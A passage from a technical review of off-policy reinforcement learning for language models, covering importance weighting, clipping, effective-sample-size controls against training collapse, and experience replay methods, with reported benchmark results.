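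Even a good evaluation method can't correct a misleading reward. With one reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that CQL's policy outperformed the doctors' by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed the part of the reward that was predictable from a patient's condition on admission, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers have made little use of value learning from old data to train language models. A 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues found that value-based methods, off-policy methods with a value network, and bootstrapping remain largely unexplored for these models. *REGEN* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rewards directly. It trains a general model on stored responses from the reinforcement learning of specialist models, and caps the probability ratios for low-scoring responses. On mathematics, coding and instruction-following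 tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the accuracy of a method that needs fresh responses, using substantially less computation.

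## Training language models on stale responses

Most reinforcement learning for language models is nominally on-policy. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or a reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. The next round uses new responses. In practice, the policy that wrote a response is almost never exactly the policy being updated, and a small mismatch can grow until it ruins the training run.

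Training on stale responses is covariate shift in the strict sense when each whole response is treated as a single input. An older version of the model writes some responses more often than the current version does, but a program that checks answers to math problems gives a response the same score whichever version wrote it.

### How new responses become off-policy

Responses become stale partly because trainers reuse each batch. *RAPID* (Huang, Anupam and colleagues, 2025) generates one large batch of responses and then makes four or eight updates with it. By the last of eight updates, the policy has changed seven times since it generated the responses. The method shortened the training of small models by 11 to 34 percent on three benchmarks, generally without a loss of accuracy.

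Sampling also runs ahead of the trainer. *Jackpot* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the responses often accounts for about 80 percent of the cost of training. Some responses are much longer than others, so a synchronous system leaves many processors idle until the last one is finished. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by writing new responses while the trainer is still updating the policy, but this makes the data stale. Staleness, or lag, is the number of updates between the policy that produced the data and the current policy. Some systems send new weights to the sampler in the middle of a response, so its beginning and end come from different policies.

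Even with identical weights, the sampler and the trainer compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, because they are usually separate programs with different number formats and low-level routines. The gap widens if the sampler uses 8-bit numbers to save time. In this case, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a difference in log-probability of about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token, a probability ratio of about 1.02. Over a long response, the differences added up to about 8.9 nats, a ratio of roughly 7,000.

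### Token ratios and sequence ratios

A policy-gradient update raises or lowers the log-probability of each token in proportion to the response's advantage, which is how much better the response scored than expected. To correct for old data, the trainer multiplies each token's contribution by an importance weight. Let μ be the policy that wrote the response and π the current one. For a prompt x and tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the token ratio and the sequence ratio are

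rₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

w = r₁ · r₂ · r₃ · …

The sequence ratio is the exact weight for a response, but its variance can grow exponentially with length, as for any trajectory.

Weighting each token by only its own ratio avoids multiplying ratios across the whole sequence, but it biases the update because it ignores how the two policies differ before and after that token. Suppose 20 percent of the old policy's proofs by induction were correct, but 80 percent of the current policy's would be. With token ratios, the update treats the decision to use induction as having a 20 percent success rate, whereas with sequence ratios the estimate would be 80 percent on average. If the policies were only a few updates apart, the two rates would normally be much closer and the bias much smaller.

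In some cases the bias affects the course of training but not the final policy. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and assign each token its own share of the penalty plus the shares of all later tokens. They prove that the expected update is zero at exactly one policy, the one that best balances reward and penalty. The proof requires that the old policies cover the relevant responses and that the model is flexible enough. Their practical algorithm limits the penalty, so the theorem doesn't fully apply to it. Still, token ratios did better than sequence ratios or no weights in their tests on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

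GSPO weights each response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is w^(1/T) for a response of T tokens, where w is the product of the ratios. If w is 22,000 and T is 1,000, the weight is 1.01. Such a small power flattens the weights almost completely, so their variance is low, but the weighted data still mostly represent the old policy.

### The clipped objective of PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard algorithm for several updates on the same batch. For each token, it maximizes

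min(rₜ · A, clip(rₜ, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where A is the advantage and clip moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest limit. A common choice for ε is 0.2.

PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without this network by having the policy generate a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response has that same advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, those two get an advantage of 1.62 and the others get -0.54.

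A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by more than 20 percent if the advantage A is positive, or fallen by more than 20 percent if A is negative. By contrast, a token with a capped importance weight still affects the update. PPO's clip does not limit large ratios when A is negative. A token with a ratio of 5 keeps its full weight in that case, so some implementations add another limit.

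The clip mainly limits how far one batch can move the policy, and it works less well on old data. *BAPO* (2025) reports that with staler data, GRPO clips more tokens, training becomes less stable, and the policy's outputs lose variety faster. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) compares the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 with a range of 0 to 5. The wide range clips few tokens and allows strong early learning from very stale responses, so these responses contain useful information that a narrow range discards. However, the wide range also lets through updates that destabilize training.

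The main options accept different biases. CISPO, in the table below, caps large token ratios without removing any token from the update.

| Method | Weight in the update | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence ratio | Product of all token ratios | None, unless capped |
| Token ratio | rₜ | Ignores differences before and after the token |
| PPO and GRPO | rₜ, or zero when clipped | The same, and drops tokens that have already moved far |
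| CISPO | rₜ, up to a cap | The same as the token ratio, and understates large ratios |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response, or zero when clipped | Corrects only a small part of the mismatch |

### ESS before a collapse

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on competition math problems with a lag of up to ten updates. They used batches of 512 responses and capped sequence ratios at 8. The ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler and the current policy then rose sharply, and accuracy plunged. The same changes occurred in the same order when a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on grade-school math problems. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the smaller model's accuracy fell to almost zero within about 50 updates.

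Their remedy, called variance controlled policy optimization (VCPO), has two parts. The first adjusts the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update:

η_eff = η · √(ESS ratio of this batch / ESS ratio on-policy).

The ESS ratio is the ESS divided by the batch size. The square root comes from a common rule of thumb for Adam, a widely used optimizer, that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If a batch of 512 responses has an ESS of only 20, the rule divides the learning rate by about 5. The denominator matters because the sampler and trainer compute different probabilities for the same response even without lag. In a task with long responses and calls to external tools, the on-policy ESS ratio was only 0.55.

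The second part is a baseline, a number that the trainer subtracts from every reward. A fixed baseline doesn't change the expected update, but it can reduce the variance. Huang and colleagues derived the best single value,

b = Σ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖² · Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖²,

where Rᵢ is the reward of response i and gᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. Responses with large weights and large gradients therefore determine most of the baseline. Take two responses with equal gradient norms, weights of 4 and 1, and rewards of 1 and 0. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, so the first response would enter the update with a factor of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The new baseline is 16/17, or 0.94, which reduces this factor to 0.24. In practice the baseline is an estimate from the same batch, so it adds a small bias. Computing it increased the time per update by 19 percent.

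The table compares VCPO with synchronous training.

| Task | Maximum lag with VCPO | Synchronous accuracy | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO accuracy | VCPO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 143.2 | 41.9% | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 10 | 72.0% | 134.4 | 71.6% | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 (with tools) | 2 | 26.7% | 420.2 | 27.8% | 168.9 |

On AIME 2025, a hard math exam, VCPO took about 42 hours on four GPUs to match the best accuracy of synchronous training, which took about 105 hours. This is the largest speedup that Huang and colleagues report, and it comes from the run with a lag of only two. The asynchronous run was about 1.8 times as fast per update. It also used fewer updates, 220 instead of 300, but the number needed to match a given accuracy is uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems.

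The asynchronous system saves the time, and VCPO keeps that system stable. The tool-use run collapsed even at a lag of two with capped sequence ratios alone. VCPO remained stable in a test with lags of up to 128. A KL penalty in the reward, another common safeguard, didn't prevent collapse at a lag of 12 and lowered the best accuracy.

### A fixed discrepancy and a growing lag

Li and colleagues separate the numerical mismatch from the effect of stale weights. They run the trainer once more with the sampler's old weights, which gives a third probability for every token. Call it π_old. Then

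log(π/μ) = log(π/π_old) + log(π_old/μ).

The first term on the right is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.30, the trainer gives it 0.31 with the same weights, and the current policy gives it 0.40. The total difference in log-probability is about 0.29 nats, with about 0.25 from lag and 0.03 from numerics.

One study trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 updates, with three runs per setting. In the stale setting, the sampler kept its original weights throughout. The numerical discrepancy of an 8-bit sampler stayed close to 0.02 nats per token, while the lag of a stale sampler grew about a hundredfold.

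Without importance weights, the lag biases the updates, and the biased updates increase the lag. Suppose a token often leads to wrong answers. The first updates make it less likely under the current policy, but the stale sampler keeps producing it as often as before. Each new batch then pushes its probability down as if the policy had not changed, so the policy moves further than it would in on-policy training, and the next update is even more biased. An importance ratio weakens the push as the token becomes rarer under the current policy.

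In symbols, let Δ be the total change in the parameters since the sampler last received new weights, g the on-policy gradient and b the bias that remains after correction. For small changes, b is roughly -MΔ for some matrix M, so

Δ_next = Δ + η · (g + b) ≈ (I - ηM) · Δ + η · g.

In any direction where M has a negative eigenvalue, the error grows by a constant factor per update until the sampler gets new weights. The measurements fit this account. In unweighted training with a correction called score centering, tokens with a negative advantage had an average log-ratio of -0.66 after 20 updates, compared with -0.37 for tokens with a positive advantage. With importance weights, the two groups had about the same average.

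Score centering, which Martin Marek and Max Ryabinin introduced in 2026, fixes a different problem. When the current policy generates the responses, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, so a constant advantage has no average effect. With a mismatched sampler, the average isn't zero, so even a constant advantage moves the policy. Score centering removes this effect by subtracting the average gradient under the sampler. The table shows Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on 64 test puzzles, with eight attempts at each, after 40 updates.

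| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Importance weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | not tested | 31.7% | 30.3% |

The model started at 8.2 percent accuracy, and on-policy training raised it to 46.5 percent. Centering is enough to correct the numerical discrepancy, which biases each update by about the same amount. Stale data need weights as well as centering, but no correction came close to on-policy accuracy.

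PPO failed completely with the stale sampler because its ratio compared the current policy with the trainer's policy just before each batch. That ratio starts at 1 in every batch, however old the responses are. The discrepancy-lag correction instead clips a ratio measured against the sampler's weights, which includes the lag.

Importance weighting failed on Qwen3-1.7B. At update 11 the ESS of the token ratios fell below one half, and from then on the gap between the policy and the on-policy result was larger than the normal difference between independent runs. By update 30 the gap was 152 times that difference, and the final accuracy was 0.5 percent, down from 33.4 percent before training. A few very large ratios made the ESS fall below one half sooner than update 14, when it would have done so if the log-ratios had been normally distributed. Li and colleagues saved these models only every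 five updates, so the gap may not have exceeded the normal difference at exactly the update when the ESS fell below one half.

Discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) applies a PPO clip to the lag, uses centering for the numerical discrepancy, and copies the current weights to the sampler when the effective sample size (ESS) of the lag ratios falls below one half. On Qwen3-1.7B it reached 51.9 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for on-policy training, and each run copied the weights only once in 40 updates. Importance weighting with the same copying rule averaged 36.6 percent because one of its three runs collapsed.

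In its present form, DLC is slow. An update took 113 seconds, compared with 53 for importance weighting and 50 for on-policy training. Copying the weights takes less than two seconds, so copying them every time would have been faster and more accurate in this experiment, which imposed staleness in order to study it. In a real asynchronous system, overlapping work would have to save more time than DLC adds.

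### Rules that adapt to the batch

A fixed clip range treats every batch alike, however stale it is. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, instead set the cap from the data, using a method called P3O that Fakoor and two colleagues had introduced for games and simulated robots in 2019. Let e be the ESS of the batch's token ratios as a fraction of the number of tokens. P3O minimizes the average over tokens of

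-min(rₜ, e) · A · log π(yₜ | …) + (1 - e) · KL(π‖μ),

treating min(rₜ, e) and e as constants when it calculates the gradient. When all ratios are equal to 1, e is 1 and the update is the same as GRPO's. As the ratios spread out, the cap falls and the penalty for moving away from the old policy grows. For ratios of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, e is 0.89, so the weights become 0.5, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.89. P3O thus weakens even tokens that need no correction, but it never removes one entirely.

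P3O and GRPO differed most clearly with an 8-bit sampler on Qwen3-8B-Base. Both peaked at update 16, with average rewards of 0.55 for P3O and 0.54 for GRPO. GRPO then fell below 0.1 by update 27, while P3O stayed above 0.49 until update 35. GRPO was a fairly weak baseline in this test because it had no correction for the numerical mismatch introduced by the 8-bit sampler. In asynchronous training on grade-school problems, GRPO with a separate behavior weight was ahead in the middle of the run, and P3O was ahead at 22 of the last 23 steps. Fakoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

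In another of their tests, the recorded probabilities were wrong. They set the sampler's temperature to 0.6, which made its choices less random, but the engine recorded the probabilities from before this adjustment. The ESS therefore did not reflect the change, and both methods collapsed.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) uses the ESS to set how much to flatten the sequence ratios. For each group of responses to the same prompt, it raises the ratios to the largest power between 0 and 1 that keeps the ESS at or above 85 percent of the group size. The ESS never rises as the power increases, so a simple search finds this power. For example, if seven of eight responses have a ratio of 1 and the eighth has a ratio of 10, the ESS is 2.7, and the target is 6.8. A power of 0.40 reduces the 10 to about 2.5, which raises the ESS to the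 target.

TETPO then divides the weights by their group average, which gives the eighth response a weight of 2.1, and applies the usual PPO clip with a limit of 1.2. If this response has a positive advantage, the clip removes it from the update, even though flattening alone never gives a response a weight of zero.

With lags drawn evenly from 1 to 32, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 44.4 percent accuracy on five math benchmarks when trained with TETPO, compared with 42.3 for M2PO, 39.0 for GSPO and 34.2 for GRPO. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 18.5 percent with TETPO and 16.2 with the best alternative. These scores are averages of three runs. The ratios were approximate because the sampler excluded unlikely tokens and the recorded probabilities did not account for this. The comparison did not include VCPO, the competing method most similar to TETPO.

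M2PO limits the second moment of the log-ratios instead of the ESS. It removes the tokens with the largest (log rₜ)² until the average over the remaining tokens is below a threshold. The recommended threshold is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical log-ratio of ±0.2, or a ratio of about 0.8 or 1.2. M2PO treats ratios of 5 and 1/5 as equally extreme, whereas the ESS responds mainly to large ratios.

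Results for M2PO depend heavily on who tests it and how.

- Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues found it second best on Qwen3, although its accuracy peaked early and then declined.
- *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes it as a strong baseline for a model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's own method beat it by 1.4 points on very stale data.
- Huang and colleagues saw it collapse at a lag of 12, when it sometimes removed nearly all tokens.
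- Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0 percent on Qwen3-8B with a sampler that never received new weights, and 23.8 percent on Qwen3-1.7B with a maximum lag of four.

A likely reason is that batches with mixed lags are harder for M2PO than batches with one fixed lag. Huang and colleagues suggest this, and note that their batches mixed lags, while M2PO's developers appear to have used a fixed one.

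Masking whole sequences is cruder still, since it discards every response whose ratio is outside a chosen range. Huang and colleagues tried limits of 2 and 8 at a lag of 12, and at both limits the method could discard almost every response. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a more selective rule that discards only responses with both a negative advantage and a large average mismatch per token. Of the clipping and masking methods that Huang and colleagues compared, capping sequence ratios at 8 delayed collapse the longest.

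Chen and colleagues change the data before applying importance weights. In their extreme test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model writes the responses used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Training with capped importance weights collapsed. Their method keeps each sampled token with probability min(1, π/(λμ)), where λ controls how many are discarded, while training the small model to imitate the large one. With this method, training worked about as well as on-policy training for up to 300 updates. Because random rejection works by removing tokens that the small model overproduces, it can't add any that the model never writes.

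These comparisons do not establish a single ranking of the methods. Most of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 14 billion. Most runs last between 40 and a few hundred updates, and each method's developers usually choose the settings for its competitors. In Li and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-8B, one per method, plain importance weighting reached 51.0 percent, DLC 49.6 and VCPO 42.6, compared with 55.3 for on-policy training. But these runs kept the sampler fixed for 40 updates, quite unlike the system for which Huang and colleagues designed VCPO. They also used a simpler optimizer than Adam, on which VCPO's square-root rule is based. On this evidence, simple weights are a hard baseline to beat when the policy is frequently copied to the sampler.

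### Does a low ESS cause the collapse?

Huang and colleagues conclude that noisy updates from a few dominant responses cause the collapse. The order of events supports this, and so does the success of VCPO, which makes smaller updates when the ESS is low. But large updates also lower the ESS by moving the policy away from the sampler, so VCPO may work partly because smaller updates keep the policy close to the sampler.

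One of their tests shows that a low ESS is not enough to cause a collapse. They reduced the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ and kept it fixed. The ESS was similar and training was more stable, but it was slower and ended with lower accuracy than VCPO. The harm therefore depends on the size of the update as well as on the noise.

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) also points to the size of the updates. In its experiments with Llama models, the sampler received new weights every S updates. The product of S and the learning rate determined whether training collapsed, but the timing depended only on the learning rate. Collapse came after 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whether S was barely large enough to cause it or several times larger. If the ESS determined the timing, a larger S should have made training collapse sooner. But the measurements were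 S updates apart, so when S was 32, a collapse before the 32nd update could have gone unnoticed.

A low effective sample size (ESS) does not explain every collapse. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* traces the failures to tokens with a negative advantage that the current policy would hardly ever write, and in particular to updates on the text that follows them. Such tokens barely affect the ESS. If 10 of 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 0.01 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the ESS is still 99 percent, whereas a single token with a ratio of 100 would lower it to 11 percent. The text after an unlikely token can have ordinary token ratios even though the current policy would almost never reach it. Token ratios are biased in this way because they leave out how likely the current policy is to produce the preceding text.

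Li and colleagues observed another kind of failure that statistics on old data can miss. When the weights were not copied, two of three DLC runs on Qwen3-1.7B ended below their starting accuracy and wrote answers of only about 26 tokens. Their predictions still looked normal on text from the old sampler. The change was visible only in their own responses, where about 90 percent of the KL divergence from the initial model came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 1 in 1,000. Before the collapse, that share was at most 14 percent. The old responses contained too few such tokens to reveal the problem. Similarly, a sample can have a high ESS even if it has no examples from an important region.

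The thresholds are not interchangeable either. Li and colleagues use token ratios, for which an ESS of 50 percent means a very large mismatch. Huang and colleagues use sequence ratios, and their tool-use task had an ESS just above that threshold, at 55 percent, even on-policy. A monitoring system therefore needs its own on-policy reference for each task, model and type of ratio, and should also test fresh responses from the current policy.

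A direct test of the noise explanation would be to train on fresh responses but randomly discard most of each batch, so that the number left matched the ESS of a stale run. The updates would be about as noisy as in the stale run, but without any bias from old data. If training still collapsed at the same learning rate, noise alone would be enough to cause the collapse. If training only slowed, the bias in stale updates would be the more likely cause.

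## Choosing which old data to keep and replay

Importance weights and clipping apply to old data already in a training batch. A trainer can limit the mismatch earlier by choosing which records to keep, how long to keep them and how often to reuse them. Discarding usable records wastes computation, but keeping records that no longer resemble the current policy's behavior can reduce accuracy.

### Buffer size, age and replay ratio

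Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, describe a buffer with three numbers:

- The capacity is the number of steps the buffer can hold.
- The age of the oldest policy is the number of updates since the agent recorded the oldest step in the buffer.
- The replay ratio is the number of updates per new step.

If a full buffer drops its oldest step whenever a new one arrives, then

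age of the oldest policy = capacity × replay ratio.

DQN normally stores a million steps and makes one update for every four new steps, so its replay ratio is 0.25 and its oldest data are 250,000 updates old. Each update draws 32 steps, so a step is used eight times on average before it leaves the buffer.

Doubling the replay ratio halves the play needed for a given number of updates but doubles the age of the oldest data. Doubling the buffer's capacity makes the data more varied but also doubles their age. To keep the data in a large buffer recent, the agent has to play more for each update.

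Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age separately for Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They used 14 Atari games, with three runs per game and the same number of updates in every run. The table shows the median percentage change in score from the standard settings.

| Steps stored | Oldest policy 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | -31.9 | -70.0 | -78.1 | -74.9 |
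| 316,000 | +12.4 | -57.4 | -73.9 | -76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | 0 | -56.8 | -77.4 |
| 3.2 million | not run | +13.0 | -16.7 | -72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | +28.7 | -54.6 |

Scores generally rise with larger buffers and more recent data, but these settings also involve more play. For example, the agent with a buffer of 10 million steps and oldest data 250,000 updates old played ten times as much as the standard one. Keeping the replay ratio at 0.25 makes the comparison fairer because all agents then have equal amounts of play and training. Compared with a buffer of a million steps, scores are then 31.9 percent lower with 100,000 steps and 28.7 percent higher with 10 million, even though the oldest data are 100 times as old in the largest buffer as in the smallest. Variety was therefore more important than age for Rainbow over this range.

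A replay buffer ten times as large improved Rainbow but not the original DQN. Fedus and colleagues traced the difference to Rainbow's n-step returns, which add up several recorded rewards before relying on the network's estimate of later rewards. This is surprising because the recorded rewards depend on the old policy's actions, and Rainbow does not correct for that.

Recent data were also worse in two games with very rare rewards, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. With 10 million steps stored, cutting the age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates raised scores in most games but sharply lowered them in these two. Agents that learned only from their newest policies' data did not seem to find the rewards.

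A trainer can draw recent steps more often and still draw old ones occasionally, instead of setting a strict age limit. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compared sampling rules with the same average recency on simulated humanoid robots. A rule that gradually favored newer steps across the whole buffer did best. The rule that concentrated most on a few steps did worse than uniform sampling from a million steps.

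### Prioritized replay

Uniform sampling spends as many updates on steps that the network already predicts well as on surprising ones. Prioritized experience replay, which Tom Schaul and three colleagues introduced in 2015, draws step i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α.

Here pᵢ is the size of the step's temporal-difference error plus a small constant, and α ranges from 0 (uniform sampling) to 1. To offset the oversampling, the method multiplies each update by

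(1/(N · P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of stored steps, and divides by the largest such weight. The power β rises to 1 during training.

Suppose a buffer holds four steps with errors of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and α is 0.5. The step with the error of 4 has a probability of 0.4, and each of the others has a probability of 0.2. With β = 1, the first step gets a weight of 0.5 and the others get 1. Since 0.4 × 0.5 equals 0.2 × 1, every step has the same average influence as under uniform sampling.

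These weights correct for prioritized replay's uneven sampling from the buffer. They restore the buffer's own distribution, q, but don't reduce the gap between q and p, so prioritized replay can still train on badly outdated data even when its weights are exact. If the old policy took the surprising action with probability 0.5 and the current policy takes it with probability 0.1, a policy-gradient update needs another factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to correct for the change in policy.

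### What replay saves in language-model training

Yang and colleagues note that replay is less necessary for language models than for robots, because generating a new response takes only forward passes through the model. But generation still accounts for most of the compute used in training, so reusing responses can save a lot of it. Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues tested a buffer that keeps the newest responses and samples them uniformly in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026), which the blog post *RL Experience Replay* (2026) explains.

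Suppose W processors write responses and T processors train. Without a buffer, W/T has to match the ratio of the computation needed to write a batch to the computation needed to train on it, or one group will wait for the other. With a buffer, the trainer can reuse responses, so W/T can be lower. An update takes 1 + W/T units of computation, where training alone takes 1. Changing from six writers and two trainers to five and three reduces this from 4 units to 2.67.

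Under the simplifying assumptions of their theory, the best average number of uses per response is

y = √(μ / (ρ + 1/x)).

Here μ is the compute needed to write a response relative to training on it, x is the number of updates a response stays in the buffer, and ρ measures how strongly stored responses are correlated. With μ = 4, x = 10 and ρ = 0.15, the trainer should use each response four times. If writing a response took only as much compute as training on it, the trainer should use each one twice.

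The formula applies in the limit of a very small learning rate, where the policy hardly changes while a response is in the buffer. Staleness then adds variance but no significant bias. The formula can therefore guide reuse when the mismatch is mild, but it does not show when data become too old to use.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B on competition math, a well-chosen buffer cut the computation spent on generation by up to 40 percent without lowering accuracy. Arnal and colleagues mainly used GRPO, whose token ratios partly correct the mismatch. But training at high replay ratios was more stable with AsymRE, a loss that omits the token ratios and so leaves the mismatch uncorrected.

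### Priorities that decay with age

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that old priorities mislead a fast-changing language model. Their method, FreshPER, gives a response the priority

(|reward| + ε) · exp(-age/τ),

where ε is a small constant and τ is usually 500 training steps. The exponential comes from the bound ESS ≤ n · exp(-KL), together with a rough assumption that the KL divergence grows in proportion to age. After each update on new responses, the trainer makes two more on replayed ones.

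The table shows the best result during training for five of the seven main tasks.

| Task | Model size | On-policy | Prioritized replay without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME (competition math) | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, easy version (box-pushing puzzle) | 0.5B | 0.493 | -0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake from images (navigation) | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
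| Geometry questions with diagrams | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

These differences are large, but they probably do not all come from the decay. The image-based FrozenLake run lasted at most 100 steps, so with the sampling exponent α of 0.6, the trainer would draw its oldest responses only about 11 percent less often than new ones with the same reward, or about 30 percent less often if age counts all three updates per step. This alone seems unlikely to raise the success rate from 0.25 to 0.63. The version without decay also used the weights that correct for prioritized sampling, while FreshPER by default did not, so the comparison changed two things at once.

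Ma and colleagues used one random seed, and the results seem to vary a lot between runs. On a text version of FrozenLake, FreshPER scored 0.305 in the main results but 0.266 in a separate test with apparently the same settings. On-policy training scored 0.297. The on-policy baseline also made only one update per batch of new responses, so the comparison controls for the amount of data generated but not for the amount of training.

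It is unclear whether FreshPER corrects the remaining mismatch. The buffer stores the old policy's probabilities, so a correction is possible. However, the paper defines the clipped ratio relative to the policy just before each update, which would mean handling old responses as if they were fresh.

### Replaying rare successes and failures

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) prioritize individual responses by the size of their advantage in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. If one of eight answers to a prompt is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is -0.38. With α = 0.5, the trainer draws the correct answer about 2.65 times as often as each wrong one. The method deletes responses older than ten steps. Every batch contains all the usable new responses, plus half as many old ones.

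The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks over three training runs. In the naive versions, old and new responses share a limited number of places in the batch, and the trainer replays whole groups of responses.

| Qwen3 model | GRPO | Naive uniform replay | Advantage-prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.18% | 11.30% | 11.79% |
| 1.7B | 15.86% | 15.77% | 16.46% |
| 4B | 27.77% | 26.94% | 29.43% |

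The 4B model's gain is the largest but also the least certain, because its results had a standard deviation of 2.25 points across runs. The gains of about 0.6 points for the smaller models are large relative to the variation between their runs. A single 8B run with smaller batches showed no gain.

Yoo and colleagues say that they do not correct the bias. The clipped ratio uses the stored probabilities, which limits the influence of old responses but does not reweight them to match the current policy. The advantages also stay at their old values. If the policy now solves the same prompt six times out of eight, a correct answer should have an advantage of 0.58, but its stored advantage is still 2.65. Yoo and colleagues omit the usual weights for prioritized sampling because, at full strength, they would give the same average update as uniform replay.

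In single runs of the 1.7B model, raising the age limit for replayed data from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.6 to 15.3 percent. Even with the 60-step limit, the trainer clipped fewer than 1 percent of the replayed token ratios. A low clipping rate is therefore weak evidence that old data are safe to use.

### Filling batches with useful groups

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers are correct or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, keeps generating answers to more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups, meaning those with both correct and wrong answers. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the groups that aren't mixed with the newest mixed groups from earlier steps. This method is called group prioritized off-policy optimization, or POPO.

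| Task and model | GRPO accuracy | DAPO accuracy | POPO accuracy | DAPO time | POPO time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 51.6% | 61.5% | 60.4% | 5.6 h | 3.2 h |
| Visual geometry, 3B | 44.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 11.2 h | 6.8 h |
| Math, 1.5B | 53.8% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 30 h | 16 h |
| Math, 7B | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 55 h | 34 h |

POPO roughly matched DAPO's accuracy while taking 57 to 62 percent as long on three tasks and about half as long on the 1.5B math task. On Countdown it needed 205,000 responses, compared with DAPO's 877,000.

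Unlike Yoo and colleagues, Mao and colleagues correct for the old policy explicitly. They multiply each token's usual clipped loss by

probability just before the update / probability when the old policy wrote the token.

The clip still limits how far the update can move from the current policy, not from the older one. The correction still has the usual bias of per-token ratios.

Both the selection and the correction mattered on Countdown. Training collapsed when the trainer drew useful groups at random from a buffer ten times the batch size, even with the correction. It also collapsed when the trainer used only recent groups but treated them as fresh, without the correction. When the trainer used a ratio that corrected for the old policy and also clipped relative to that policy, training avoided collapse but was slower.

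### A replay system and its variance argument

*ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) replays responses the trainer has already used to keep it busy when new ones arrive late. Replayed responses can make up at most half of each batch and can be at most one model version old. ReFlow applies importance weights and then halves the weight of replayed responses, so they normally account for at most a third of an update.

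ReFlow processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many training tokens per second as the other systems when training Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on math problems, using up to 128 GPUs. This measure favors replay because it counts a response's tokens every time the response is reused. In the reward curves, which are better evidence, an 8B model reached a similar training reward substantially sooner with ReFlow than with the other systems. ReFlow also moves processors between generating responses and training as needed, so replay alone may not explain the speedup.

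Tian and colleagues argue that replay can make updates less noisy. Let v_new and v_old be the variances of the gradients from new and replayed data, and let Δ bound the bias of the replayed data. If the errors are uncorrelated and replay has a share a of the update, the expected squared error is at most

(1 - a)² · v_new + a² · (v_old + Δ²).

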